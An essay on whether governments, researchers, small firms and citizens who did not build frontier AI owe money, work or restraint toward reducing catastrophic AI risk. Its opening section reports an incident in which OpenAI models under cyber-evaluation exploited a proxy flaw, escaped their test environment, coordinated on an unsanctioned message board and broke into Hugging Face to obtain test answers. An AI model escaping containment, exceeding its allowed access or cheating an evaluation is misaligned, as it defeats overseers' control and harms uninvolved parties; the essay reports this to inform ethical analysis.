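# Duties of those who did not create catastrophic AI risk to help reduce it

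## The question, the actors and the terms

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that AI systems, through misuse, accident or loss of human control, cause mass death or comparable damage to civilisation. The main creators of this risk are the frontier developers, a handful of companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The danger extends far beyond their employees and customers, since even people who have never used AI could die in an engineered pandemic. Hardly anyone disputes that the developers must keep their own systems safe, but the duties of non-creators are less clear. Non-creators are the governments, academics, smaller firms and private citizens who did not build the systems that pose the risk, though some of them contributed indirectly. The question is whether they owe money, work or restraint toward reducing the risk, and if so, how much.

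Philosophers have long argued over similar questions, such as who must rescue a drowning stranger, feed people in a distant famine, or pay for the damage from a warming climate. AI differs from climate change in who creates the risk. Billions of people emit greenhouse gases and many past emitters are dead, whereas the frontier AI developers are few, rich and still at work. The reply that those who create the risk should pay for it is therefore more natural for AI than for climate change, and anyone who argues that other people have duties must answer this objection.

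### The risk at the end of 2026

In November 2026, *AI #195*, an issue of the commentator Zvi's newsletter, listed new models from Anthropic (Claude Fable 5.2), OpenAI (two versions of GPT-6.2) and Google. That same week Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time. It raised more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that campaigns on these risks.

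The best-known recent failure of control happened in July 2026, while OpenAI was measuring how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. OpenAI (2026) explained that it had switched off the filters that normally block such activity, to see the models' full ability, and had confined them to an environment whose only opening was a proxy for installing software packages. The models found a previously unknown flaw in the proxy and moved through OpenAI's research network to a machine with internet access. They then inferred that Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models and data, might hold the solutions to the test, and broke into its servers to get them. Two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, reviewed the incident. According to TechCentral.ie's *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach*, they found that 1,200 agents (AI programs that pursue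 a task by themselves) had exchanged about 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face.

Nobody died, and the damage was modest. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports that the agents ran code on dozens of servers and exposed some private data, but that OpenAI said customer data and services were unaffected. The incident is evidence that a leading developer's containment can fail without the developer noticing in time, and that the failure can harm a company that had no part in the test, but not that current systems can cause a catastrophe. The larger fears rest on forecasts. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), named loss of control and misuse for cyberattacks and bioterrorism among the serious risks. IBTimes UK also quotes his warning that within six to twelve months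 a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet. That warning is one executive's guess about a competitor's accident, and even a takeover of the internet would fall well short of mass death.

The companies have started to act on their worries, at least a little. On 30 November, Anthropic said it would delay the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. It also said it would wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using that model for research on its successors. The same day, OpenAI's leaders called for limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*.

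There are reasons to discount what the companies say. *AI leaders beg* (Ya Libnan, 2026), a reprint of an Axios article, reports that David Sacks, co-chair of the US president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that large companies can afford but start-ups cannot. *The MisAnthropic Statement* accuses Anthropic of racing to build what it warns about and of using safety as a brand. Neither charge implies that the risk is small. A delay that sets a company back against its rivals is better evidence of sincere worry than an essay is, though six weeks is not long. None of this gives a reliable probability of catastrophe, so any argument about duties has to work without one.

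The developers also say that they cannot deal with the problem alone. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wrote that the risks depend on the people who build AI and on "the societies that govern it", and he asked for legislation. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which 1,386 employees of frontier companies signed in July, asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing automated AI research. It argues that competition discourages any one company or country from slowing by itself. Readers may be suspicious of this argument because it gives competitors a convenient reason not to stop. But Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, writes for a research group that sells no models, and he goes further than Amodei. He thinks that reaching a very low level of risk would take many years of slowdown, much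 longer than the American lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. If he is right, even the most conscientious developer could not reduce the risk that far alone. That would leave something for others to do, but it would not show that they have a duty to do it.

### Looking back and looking forward

Hugging Face reported the July intrusion to law enforcement before it knew whose models were behind it, and The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* predicted that the incident would raise questions of liability. Those questions concern backward-looking responsibility, which covers who did this, who deserves blame and who should pay for the damage. Forward-looking responsibility concerns the next incident. People have this kind of responsibility when they ought to see to something, whether or not they are to blame for the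 need, as a fire brigade is responsible for putting out fires it did not start.

In *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Buddeberg (2026) observes that the debate about AI has concentrated on authorship and liability, and she argues for a broader idea of responsibility. She draws on the philosopher Karl-Otto Apel, who held that all human beings share a responsibility for discovering common problems and making sure that somebody is given the task of solving them. On her reading, the degree of responsibility varies with a person's power to act. Apel's idea would include everyone who did not create the risk, but it leaves open who should do what. The political theorist David Miller uses a narrower term, remedial responsibility, for a special obligation to put a bad situation right. Forward-looking responsibility overlaps with this but also covers other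 duties. As Persson and Hedlund (2021) point out in *The future of AI in our hands?*, one can also be responsible for steering a technology in a good direction.

*Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes causal responsibility from the duties of a role, legal liability and moral responsibility. It suggests that a cause is a necessary element of a set of conditions that together suffice for the outcome. Suppose a developer needs a million subscribers to pay for a training run and has a million and a half. No single subscriber made the difference, but each counts as a cause because she belongs to some group of exactly a million that would have been enough, and that group would have fallen short without her. By this test, a great many people who did not create the risk are still among its causes. They differ from the developers in causal distance, which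 is how remote or small their contribution is and how far it works only through other people's choices.

### Kinds of duty

A legal duty exists because a law lays it down, while a moral duty can exist without one. Porter and colleagues' example of a legal duty is the EU AI Act's requirement that producers of high-risk systems assess them before deployment. Their examples of moral duties are the duty not to harm others without justification and, in some circumstances, the duty to come to their aid. For frontier AI, legal and moral duties can differ widely at present. Ya Libnan reported that there were still no new laws eleven weeks after Amodei's first call for oversight. Any duties non-creators have are mostly not set out in law.

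Some good acts go beyond duty. J. O. Urmson's "Saints and Heroes" (1958) describes a doctor who volunteers to work in a city struck by plague. People admire him, but they do not reproach the colleague who stays at home. An engineer who gives up most of her salary to work on AI safety probably also goes beyond duty. The usual test of whether an act is a duty is whether others could fairly blame someone for not doing it. The test is rough, because people disagree about blame too, but it distinguishes what citizens must do from what it would merely be good for them to do.

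Duties can be perfect or imperfect. A perfect duty fixes what a person must do, such as repay a loan on Friday. An imperfect duty is just as real but leaves some choice of when, how and how much to contribute. Kant's classic example is the duty to help people in need. Nobody can help everyone, so refusing on a single occasion may be all right, which makes the duty hard to tell from an optional kindness in that instance. The difference is that a person who goes a lifetime without helping anybody has failed in their duty.

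An enforceable duty is one that others may rightly compel an actor to fulfil, for example by tax or law. This is a moral claim, so a duty can be enforceable before any law enforces it. Mill wrote in *Utilitarianism* (1861) that every duty is by its nature something others may exact, like a debt, though he allowed that there can be good reasons not to exact it. Kant thought that duties such as helping others cannot be compelled from outside. Ordinary practice falls somewhere between these views. Governments don't imprison people for refusing to give to charity, but they do tax them to pay for hospitals and disaster relief, which turns a general duty to help into a specific sum owed. Duties to reduce AI risk could likewise be left voluntary or enforced. The accord that the developers signed at the White House in September was voluntary, and Amodei has since argued that only a legal mandate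 can make everyone comply.

### What can count as a contribution

A safety contribution is anything an actor gives to reduce the risk, whether money, research, regulation, information, political effort or restraint. Non-creators already supply most of these.

- **Money** can go to safety research as a donation, or to a public testing body through taxes.
- **Research** includes the work that METR and Redwood did in reconstructing how the agents cooperated.
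- **Information** is what Hugging Face gave when it disclosed the July attack, five days before OpenAI announced that its own models were behind it.
- **Regulation** could take the form Amodei has suggested to Congress: compulsory risk assessments, independent audits, outside evaluators inside the companies, and a pause of 60 to 90 days before a new model may help to develop the next one.
- **Political effort** covers votes, protests and petitions. More than 1,000 people have signed the statement against Anthropic, as Hiscott and Hendrycks report.
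- **Restraint** means not doing something that would add to the risk. The physicist Max Tegmark asked for it when he urged people to think twice before buying Anthropic's shares, according to The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026).

People who take the risk seriously disagree about what reduces it, so agreeing that there is a duty to reduce it does not settle what to do. Amodei considers a halt to AI development both infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first. Lifland wants a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious about a deal. A well-meaning citizen who marches for an immediate pause is helping if Lifland is right but may be doing harm if Amodei is.

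### Four invented actors

A ground of a duty is a fact about an actor that gives the actor that duty. Three candidate grounds come up often: capacity, causal distance and ties to the developers. Capacity is an actor's ability to reduce the risk, together with what it would have to give up to do so. Ties include buying from the developers, owning shares in them or working with them. Four hypothetical non-creators show how widely these three can vary.

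The mid-sized state has ten million inhabitants and no frontier developer. Its ministries buy AI services from American companies, and its public pension fund owns shares in some of those companies. The university laboratory has a dozen researchers who study how AI models behave. The 30-person firm takes a model that anyone can download, trains it further on technical documents from the chemical industry (a step called fine-tuning) and sells the result to manufacturers. The private citizen is a schoolteacher who votes, pays for a chatbot every month and keeps her retirement savings in a fund that holds technology shares.

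| Actor | Capacity | Causal distance | Ties to developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-sized state | Can tax, regulate its own market, fund research and bargain with other states; cannot give orders to a foreign developer | Long: its purchases add slightly to developers' revenue | Customer and, through the pension fund, part-owner |
| University laboratory | Little money, rare skills in testing models | Middling: developers have used some of its published methods | Free access to one developer's models; former students on that developer's staff |
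| 30-person firm | Thin profits and no safety staff; full control over its own version of the model | Short for its own version, long for frontier models | Relies on a free release, with no contract |
| Private citizen | A vote, a voice and a little spare money and time | Very long: one subscription among millions | Customer and, through the fund, a very small shareholder |

The firm only partly fits the term "non-creator". It did not build the original model, but fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards, and if the firm's version became able to help somebody make a nerve agent, the firm would have created that part of the risk. Ya Libnan notes that safety advocates have long worried about models that people can download and customise. Sacks complains that the proposed rules carry fixed costs, which a large laboratory can absorb and the makers of small custom models cannot. Both points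 apply to this firm, which is closest to a dangerous system and has the least money to spare for making it safe. The state is in nearly the opposite position, further from the system but with more money. The laboratory relies partly on a developer's continued goodwill to find faults in that developer's models.

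## Whether those who did not cause a risk can owe anything toward reducing it

None of the four actors trained a frontier model. If people were responsible only for dangers they created, the state, the laboratory and the teacher could leave AI risk to the developers, and the firm would be responsible only for its own version of the model. Philosophers call a duty not to harm people a negative duty, and a duty to help or protect them a positive duty. A developer's duty to keep its systems under control is mainly negative. Most duties that non-creators could have would be positive, because they would involve reducing a danger that somebody else created. The case for them therefore depends on whether positive duties exist, and on whether those duties extend to a disaster that may never happen.

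### Singer's argument

The best-known argument for positive duties concerns famine. Singer (1972), in *Famine, Affluence, and Morality*, wrote at a time when nine million refugees from East Bengal lacked food, shelter and medical care. Keeping them alive for a year would cost an estimated £464 million, and the whole world had given about £65 million. Britain had given £14.75 million, more than most countries, but had already committed over £275 million to developing the supersonic airliner Concorde. His argument runs as follows:

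1. Suffering and death from lack of food, shelter and medical care are bad.
2. If people can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, they ought to do it.
3. People in rich countries can prevent some of these deaths by giving money they would otherwise spend on things of much less importance, such as new clothes they do not need for warmth.
4. So they ought to give the money, and it is wrong not to.

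Most of the dispute is about the second step. A sacrifice is of comparable importance if it means causing something comparably bad, doing something wrong in itself, or failing to promote a comparable good. On this strong version, people should keep giving until one more gift would harm them about as much as it helped others. Singer also offered a weaker version, which he said was all he needed. People ought to prevent something *very* bad if they can do so without sacrificing *anything* morally significant. For example, someone who sees a child drowning in a shallow pond ought to wade in, because muddy clothes are insignificant next to a death.

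Under both versions, distance does not matter except where it makes help less effective. The number of other people who could help does not matter either, since a passer-by at the pond is not excused by others standing around doing nothing. Neither version includes a condition about who put the child in the water, so a passer-by who did not push her in still has to pull her out.

One convincing case does not prove a general principle, and many people who would wade in reject the strong version because it demands so much. The weak version is much harder to reject, and it is enough to show that people can owe something toward reducing a danger they did not cause. How burden and ability limit what they owe is a separate question.

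### From rescue to risk

In Singer's pond example, the rescuer knows that a child is drowning and that wading in will save her, but a government that pays for AI testing doesn't know that a catastrophe is coming or that the testing will prevent it. The testing makes a catastrophe somewhat less likely, and if none comes, nobody will be able to name a person it saved. Singer's principle is about preventing bad things, so it must be amended to cover this case. Under the amended principle, if people can make something very bad less likely without sacrificing anything morally significant, they ought to do so.

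The amendment seems fair, because how probable the harm is has to count when the duty concerns a risk. Suppose no one is in the pond, but the passer-by notices that the gate from a nearby playground is open. Perhaps one open gate in a thousand leads to a drowning. He still ought to close it, since that takes two seconds. But if closing it took a week's work, he could reasonably ask how likely a drowning was.

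Singer later wrote about risks of this kind with Beckstead and Wage in *Preventing Human Extinction*. They estimate a chance of around one in a million that an asteroid large enough to cause human extinction will hit the earth this century. They also discuss other threats, including engineered diseases and "dangerous future technologies", and ask what people can do about them.

The standard way to account for probability is to calculate an expected value. Let C be the cost of a contribution, Δp the amount by which it lowers the probability of a catastrophe, and N the number of people the catastrophe would kill. The expected number of lives saved is Δp × N, and the cost per expected life saved is C ÷ (Δp × N).

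Suppose the mid-sized state, which has ten million inhabitants, spends $100 million ($10 per inhabitant) on a body that tests AI models, and that this lowers the chance of a catastrophe that would kill everyone by one in a million. With eight billion people alive, that is 8,000 lives saved in expectation, at $12,500 each. If the state's transport ministry builds crash barriers whenever they cost less than $5 million per expected life saved, the testing body's cost per life is one four-hundredth of the ministry's limit. All these numbers are invented, and the table shows how the result changes when they do.

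| Fall in probability (Δp) | Lives counted (N) | Expected lives saved | Cost per expected life |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 8 billion (everyone alive) | 8,000 | $12,500 |
| One in 100 million | 8 billion | 80 | $1.25 million |
| One in 10 billion | 8 billion | 0.8 | $125 million |
| One in a million | 10 million (the state's own people) | 10 | $10 million |
| One in 10 billion | 625 quadrillion (everyone who could ever be born) | 62.5 million | $1.60 |

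The cost, C, matters least. A state roughly knows its own budget, and C would have to rise 400-fold before the first row failed the transport ministry's test. Δp matters a great deal, because nobody can measure it and sensible people could disagree about it by a factor of ten thousand, the gap between the first and third rows. Δp could be negative if the contribution does harm.

The choice of N, the number of lives at stake, can matter more than everything else in the calculation. Karnofsky, in *Debating myself on whether “extra lives lived” are as good as “deaths prevented”*, asks whether preventing extinction is more like saving 8 billion lives, 80 billion over the next ten generations, or 625 quadrillion. With the largest figure, almost any Δp yields a large expected number of lives saved, so the result depends more on how someone values unborn people than on AI. An argument meant to persuade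 people who disagree about that value should count only those now alive.

The calculation can also be reversed to find the smallest reduction in risk that would justify the testing body's cost. With 8 billion lives and a limit of $5 million per life, the body must lower the probability of catastrophe by at least one in 400 million. If that probability is 1%, this means removing one four-millionth of the risk. The state still has to guess whether the body would achieve this, but that is easier than guessing the probability of catastrophe, because it only needs to judge whether the reduction meets the threshold.

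### Duties that do not depend on adding up lives

Many people think that morality is about what each person can fairly ask of others, and that adding up lives misses this. *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction* (Beard and Kaczmarek 2020) quotes T. M. Scanlon's contractualist test, under which an act is wrong if principles that no one could reasonably reject would forbid it. Scanlon gives weight only to people who are alive or sure to live, not to those who may never exist.

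Curran explains in *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People* that, for contractualists, people may object to a principle only because of what it does to them personally, and these objections are compared one at a time. A hundred people's headaches therefore can never jointly outweigh one person's death.

Contractualists can reach opposite conclusions about a risk depending on whether they judge each person's prospects beforehand (*ex ante*) or the harms that will befall somebody, whoever it turns out to be (*ex post*). In one of Curran's cases, exactly one person in a million will die of a disease, nobody knows who, and a pill would save that person but make all million feel sick. The *ex ante* approach rejects the pill because each person would rather run the tiny risk than take it, while the *ex post* approach favors the pill because one person could object to dying so that others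 are spared some nausea.

AI catastrophe is harder for contractualists than this. In another of Curran's cases, 100 million people each have a 0.005% chance of dying from a disease. The money available can either protect all of them, which saves 5,000 lives on average, or cure Arthur, who will almost certainly die without treatment. Arthur wins if we judge complaints beforehand, because nobody else faces more than a tiny risk. If we judge them afterwards and the risks are independent, the group wins, since around 5,000 people would otherwise die and each has a complaint as strong as Arthur's. But Curran points out that AI either goes rogue or it does not, so either everyone dies or nobody does. All 100 million then have a complaint, but she discounts each one by 99.995%, and Arthur wins again. Rethink Priorities' *If contractualism, then AMF* draws the practical conclusion that contractualism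 favours funding the Against Malaria Foundation (AMF), a charity that supplies mosquito nets.

This argument shows that Arthur comes first when the money could save him, but not that nobody owes anything when the alternative is ordinary spending. Suppose each inhabitant funds the testing body with $10 that would have gone on restaurant meals. At $5 million per life, a one-in-a-million cut in a person's own risk of death is worth $5 to her, so she could reasonably refuse to pay $10. Once the cut is bigger than one in 500,000, refusing becomes hard to justify to the people left at risk. Contractualists who judge beforehand can therefore still recognise a duty, but they need an effect about 800 times as large as people who add up lives do.

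Curran also tests her argument on the case of a volcano that has a 0.05% chance of erupting and killing ten million people in the city below. The money that would protect them could instead cure one patient, Donald. The reasoning in Arthur's case favours Donald, yet most people think a government must protect the city. Curran offers contractualists two possible replies. They can judge whole programmes, because a country that prepares for many floods and eruptions can expect to save somebody eventually. Or they can ask why the chance of saving anyone is so small. Engineers know how to protect a city and are unsure only whether the volcano will erupt, whereas people trying to shape the far future don't know what works.

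Curran thinks typical efforts against catastrophic risk fall on the wrong side of this line, but she is writing about help for people in the distant future. For people now alive, the answer depends on the measure. Stockpiling masks against an engineered pandemic resembles planning an evacuation, since masks would help if the pandemic came. Containing a highly capable model is different, because nobody has shown a method that works reliably, and OpenAI's method failed in July.

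Judging programmes as a whole also helps when there are many actors. Suppose all governments together could cut the chance of catastrophe by two percentage points. Nobody could reasonably refuse to pay a modest tax to raise the chance that everyone lives by that much, so governments together owe the programme, and each has a duty to take part. Curran notes the awkward consequence that a useless measure can be justified by being included in a justified programme. A contribution ought to add something to the whole, even if it is far too small to matter alone.

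*Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* proposes a third approach, which discounts complaints by the objective risk of harm instead of by people's ignorance about it. This may well be the better theory, but it is hard to apply to AI because no one knows the objective risk.

Riedener (2021), in *Existential risks from a Thomist Christian perspective*, takes a religious route. Drawing on Thomas Aquinas, he gives three reasons why it would be wrong for humanity to wipe itself out:

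- Humanity has a God-given end, which includes having descendants, and extinction would defeat it for good.
- Dying from technology we could not control would be a form of pride, because we would have overestimated our mastery of it.
- Human beings are the only physical creatures made in God's image, so creation would lose its most valuable part.

Causing a catastrophe would be wrong even if nobody intended it. Riedener compares this to speeding over a pedestrian crossing to get to a meeting on time. The driver doesn't want to kill anyone but fails to take due care. He therefore considers reducing the risk a perfect negative duty, which giving generously to the poor does not fulfill. He thinks non-religious people could accept much of this too, if they believe humanity has a special value or a role to live up to.

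It is unclear whose duty this is. Riedener writes about humanity collectively and sets aside what any individual ought to do. A collective duty need not bind each person. Aquinas, for example, thought that humankind must have children but that a single person may stay celibate. By analogy, the schoolteacher could leave AI safety to others as long as enough of them worked on it. The comparison with speeding also fits developers much better than it fits her. Finally, Riedener concentrates on extinction before any non-human intelligence has replaced humanity. This clearly covers a pandemic that someone engineers with an AI's help, but he leaves open what to say about machines that outlive us.

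Unlike the passer-by at the pond, non-creators are also potential victims. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump an opening bridge, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. The driver asks his passengers first, whereas OpenAI's chief executive has asked few or none of the eight billion people he may be putting at risk. Häggström wants democratic consent from a well-informed electorate, in elections where AI risk is a central issue. He does not think each person should have a veto, because that would stop every large project.

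People endangered by AI have claims against its developers. Being in danger does not by itself give them a duty to reduce it, since they may take risks with their own lives, but they can owe it to others who share the danger. A passenger who can reach the handbrake owes it to the others in the car to pull it, even though the driver is to blame. Helping also makes each person safer, which offsets part of the sacrifice. Many people seem to accept something like this. *Beliefs about the end of humanity* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2024) reports five studies with 2,147 people in the United States and China, who regarded preventing extinction as a priority for society that deserves far more resources. These findings don't establish a duty, but they make it less likely that people would reject a principle requiring them to contribute something.

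### Rights, emergencies and tiny chances

Libertarians hold that nobody may force a person to help others. Robert Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), put taxes on earnings on a par with forced labour. This is an objection to enforcing the duty, so a libertarian can still agree that it would be wrong to leave the child in the pond. AI risk is an easier case for libertarians than famine, because they think a state may protect people's rights against others, and a developer that exposes people to a risk of death without their consent threatens those rights. So they can support restraining the developer, and taxes that pay for such protection. They would not support taxing citizens mainly for the benefit of foreigners, or compelling the teacher to donate to safety research.

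Another objection is that duties of rescue apply only to emergencies with identifiable victims. The child in the pond is drowning now, whereas AI catastrophe may never come and nobody knows whom it would kill. But Singer's refugee was also someone "whose name I shall never know", and the passer-by should close the gate without knowing which child might wander through it. The victims of the worst AI catastrophes are also easy to identify, because they would be everyone. Whether such a catastrophe will happen is uncertain, which is a reason to weigh its probability. Emergencies do differ from AI risk in how long they last. A rescuer is done when the child is on dry land, but AI risk could last for decades, and a duty to do everything possible for that long would take over a person's life. An imperfect duty, which leaves room for choice, fits individuals better.

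People also worry that a tiny chance multiplied by a vast harm can justify almost anything. In the thought experiment called Pascal's mugging, an unarmed stranger asks for a man's wallet and promises him an enormous reward tomorrow. However little the man believes this, the stranger can always name a reward large enough to make handing over the wallet look worthwhile. Häggström shares some of this worry. He calculates that a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone alive amounts to 8,000 expected deaths (first row of the table). He gives that figure serious weight, but he won't declare such a risk forbidden on that basis alone. Counting 10 quadrillion future people would raise the figure to 10 billion, but he considers that an impractical detour when the risk already threatens everyone now living.

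The worry is most serious when the catastrophe itself is extremely improbable. One actor's effect on the risk can be tiny even when the risk is large, just as one firefighter may make little difference to a fire that is certainly burning. Häggström puts the present risk from AI in double-digit percentages. Many would dispute that, but even 1% would be far higher than the probability that the mugger keeps his promise.

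Small risks also add up. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would accept a 2% risk of extinction for AI's benefits. Häggström replies that if every new model carried that much risk, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after a few dozen releases (the probability passes 50% at the 35th). Judging complaints *ex post* rules out spending on risks that are already tiny, which Curran sees as an advantage. People who add up lives can avoid most of that spending too, by leaving hypothetical future people out of the sum.

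### Doubts about the risk itself

Some critics think that AI catastrophe is too speculative to ground duties. In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on the subject and found many bold claims with little support. Some papers treated conscious machines as inevitable. Others calculated the probability of catastrophe with a precision the evidence doesn't support. Almost none discussed the chips, money and politics that AI development depends on.

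These criticisms of the literature are fair, but they are not evidence that the risk is low. Bareis and colleagues collected their papers in September 2024, long before OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment. They also left out work that had not been peer-reviewed, though they acknowledge earlier findings that such work dominates the debate.

*Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper from the campaign group AlgorithmWatch (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp 2025), objects to the arithmetic. It points out that polls of experts yield personal judgments, not frequencies like those of coin tosses. It also argues that if someone multiplies even a 1% chance of extinction by a nearly infinite number of future people, no present injustice can compete with the result. The paper is right about the last row of the table, but the calculation that runs backwards avoids this problem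 because it counts only the living and tests whether an effect exceeds a modest threshold.

*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that a lack of certainty or scientific consensus does not release states from their obligation to act, and this seems right. People fit smoke alarms without a reliable estimate of the chance of fire. Häggström adds that developers must show that the risk is small before they release a model. But uncertainty should affect what those who did not create the risk contribute. While nobody knows which measures work, testing models and investigating incidents are more likely to be worthwhile than expensive schemes that assume one particular disaster.

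Another objection is that efforts to reduce catastrophic risk distract from the harm AI does today. Bareis and colleagues note that politicians and the public have limited attention, and Loi and colleagues cite the $336 million that the foundation Open Philanthropy has directed to AI safety research. But that figure does not show that the money would otherwise have gone toward holding companies to account.

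Some measures also serve both purposes. An independent investigation of the Hugging Face breach helps hold OpenAI accountable for harm to another company and reveals how containment fails. Loi and colleagues suggest that human rights violations could erode democracy and leave societies unable to cooperate against larger threats. If so, defending democratic institutions also contributes to safety. Where budgets do compete, people with a present injury have the same kind of claim as Arthur, and contractualists will usually put them first. Loi and colleagues say they take long-term risks seriously, so their objection is mostly about how much to give.

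### Whether safety work makes things worse

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, accept that AI threatens humanity and argue that safety measures may increase the danger. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will not stop her from falling, but it will let her climb higher first, so it would be wrong to give it to her. Their argument about AI has four premises:

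1. A safety failure is certain to happen, where a failure is an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the result will be.
3. Safety measures make AI more powerful by the time it first fails.
4. People should not do what they expect to make things worse.

Cappelen and colleagues consider three kinds of reply. Optimists deny that failure is certain. Cappelen and colleagues answer that safety always depends on fallible people and devices, and that near-perfect safety keeps getting harder to achieve while doing damage stays easy. Others hope to limit the damage when a failure comes. Cappelen and colleagues don't object to ordinary precautions such as antiviral drugs, as long as these don't speed up AI development, but they doubt that damage control can keep up with ever more powerful systems. Still others look beyond the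 first failure, for instance to the lessons people would learn from it. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that people could learn fast enough.

The argument is better than it sounds. Suppose a weak model is certain to fail and kill 10,000 people. A safety measure cuts the chance of failure to 50%, but any failure would then involve a stronger model and kill a million. Expected deaths rise from 10,000 to 500,000, and the measure is worth having only if it cuts the chance of failure below 1%. Rejecting the first premise is therefore not enough, because safety has to reduce the chance of failure by a larger factor than it increases the damage.

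The argument is weakest against a general duty at its third premise. That premise applies to measures that let developers continue their work, such as a test that clears a model for release or a reputation for safety that attracts investors. Limits on computer hardware or on certain kinds of research fall outside it, because they would leave AI weaker when it first fails. Cappelen and colleagues mention both kinds of limits as possible consequences of their argument. Someone who accepts the whole argument could therefore still think that non-creators have duties, but would want them to press for limits instead of paying for research that helps developers build the next model.

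### Which duties remain

A duty to maximise expected lives over all future generations does badly against these objections because it depends on how people value the unborn, is open to the mugger's reasoning, and gives present injustices almost no weight.

Singer's weak principle, restated for risk and limited to people now alive, is a much better basis for such a duty because it requires neither an identified victim nor a precise probability. Cappelen and colleagues give people who accept it reason to choose their contributions carefully, but no reason to stop contributing. Libertarians oppose enforcing the duty except to protect rights, so for most private individuals it is an imperfect moral duty.

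The contractualist duty is to take part in a joint programme that nobody could reasonably refuse. It avoids the problem of tiny probabilities, and it justifies taxation, at least to people who are not libertarians. But it gives way to the claims of people in Arthur's position, and it is strongest for measures that people have good reason to think would work.

Riedener's duty of care is the strictest of these duties, since good works elsewhere cannot offset it, and libertarians do not object to enforcing negative duties against those who impose the risk. But the duty belongs to humanity as a whole, so what an individual such as a schoolteacher owes is unclear until someone works out how to divide it.

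## How capacity creates and limits the duty

The simplest way to divide a duty is to ask the most of whoever can do the most. David Miller calls this the capacity principle. *The Capacity to Aid* (Ballivian, 2019) illustrates it with a child drowning off a beach, where the strongest swimmer seems to have the greatest responsibility to go in.

The example combines three claims about capacity. Capacity *limits* duties, because nobody has a duty to do what they cannot do. It may also *ground* a duty, if being able to help is enough to make someone responsible for helping. And it may *measure* a share, so that people who can do more owe more. Someone can accept one of these claims and reject the others. A libertarian who thinks strangers owe each other nothing still agrees that a man who can't swim does no wrong by staying on the beach. Two brothers who break a neighbour's window owe her a new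 one because they broke it, not because they can pay for it, but the brother with a job should perhaps pay more than the one still at school. And if ten equally good swimmers are on the beach, each has a reason to go in, but their ability does not determine which of them should.

### Capacity as a limit

The formula "ought implies can", usually credited to Kant, means people have a duty to do something only if they can do it. The mid-sized state cannot order an American developer to stop a training run, so it has no duty to give that order.

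"Can" has several meanings, though. A visitor who doesn't know the code to a locked medicine cabinet can physically press the right keys, but nobody would blame her for failing to open it. Much of AI safety is like this. Someone could physically type the program that would make a very capable model reliably safe, but nobody knows what to type. Non-creators therefore cannot have a duty to find a solution, although they might have a duty to help search for one.

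What people can do also depends on how long they have and who joins them. The state cannot test a frontier model this week if none of its staff know how, but it could in two years if it starts hiring now. The schoolteacher cannot pass a law, but she and a few million other voters can elect people who will. So the formula excuses people from doing what they cannot do today, but it leaves room for a duty to prepare or to act with others.

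"Ought implies can" does not work in reverse, because people have no duty to do most of the things they can do. Persson and Hedlund still think "can implies ought" makes some sense when everyone agrees that a task needs doing and asks only who should do it, as long as the burden on each person also counts. But people who agree that somebody should reduce AI risk may still think that the developers should do all of it, so showing that capable outsiders should help requires a further argument.

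### Capacity as a ground

Caney (2010), in *Climate change and the duties of the advantaged*, offers several arguments that people who can help with a problem should do so even if they did not cause it. If the person next to you at dinner suddenly becomes seriously ill and you are well placed to help, you should, and it would be odd to refuse because you did not cause the illness. Caney also argues that harming people is wrong because it stops them from pursuing their interests. Anyone who objects to harm for this reason has a reason to protect those interests from other threats too.

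His best argument is a reply to people who object to paying for a problem they didn't cause. If those who did cause it cannot pay, then either the rich pay, the poor pay, or nobody acts and the victims suffer. Somebody blameless bears a burden in all three cases, so blamelessness cannot excuse the rich in particular. The rich also have the least to complain about, because they can pay and still live well.

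Caney applies this only to what he calls the Remainder, the part of climate change that polluters cannot or should not pay for because they are dead or poor, or because human activity did not cause it. Frontier developers are alive and wealthy, so the remainder might be small if reducing AI risk took only money. But developers cannot do some of the work, however much they spend. A company cannot be its own independent auditor, pass a law that binds its rivals or sign a treaty. For these tasks the choice is between capable outsiders, less capable outsiders and nobody, and Caney's reasoning supports choosing the capable ones. A government that did the work could still charge the developers for it.

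Kingston (2021), in *International Law as a Basis for a Feasible Ability-to-pay Principle*, doubts that such arguments would persuade people who think that moral duties mostly stop at national borders. He accepts the case of the sick diner, even when helping requires a large sacrifice. He thinks someone in a remote forest should wait for hours with an ailing stranger and miss a crucial job interview if necessary. But he worries about applying the case to states, which have no moral emotions and compete with each other in a way that diners do not. He proposes asking states to pay according to ability only for goals they have already agreed to pursue together.

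That version would win support more easily, but it would let a state avoid the duty by never agreeing to anything. Kingston is writing about what is politically feasible, and people can have a duty without being persuaded of it. Persons and states also differ less than he suggests. Whether or not governments have feelings, if each of the mid-sized state's ten million inhabitants has a small duty to help, their government is the obvious means of carrying it out.

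### Duties of people who are well placed

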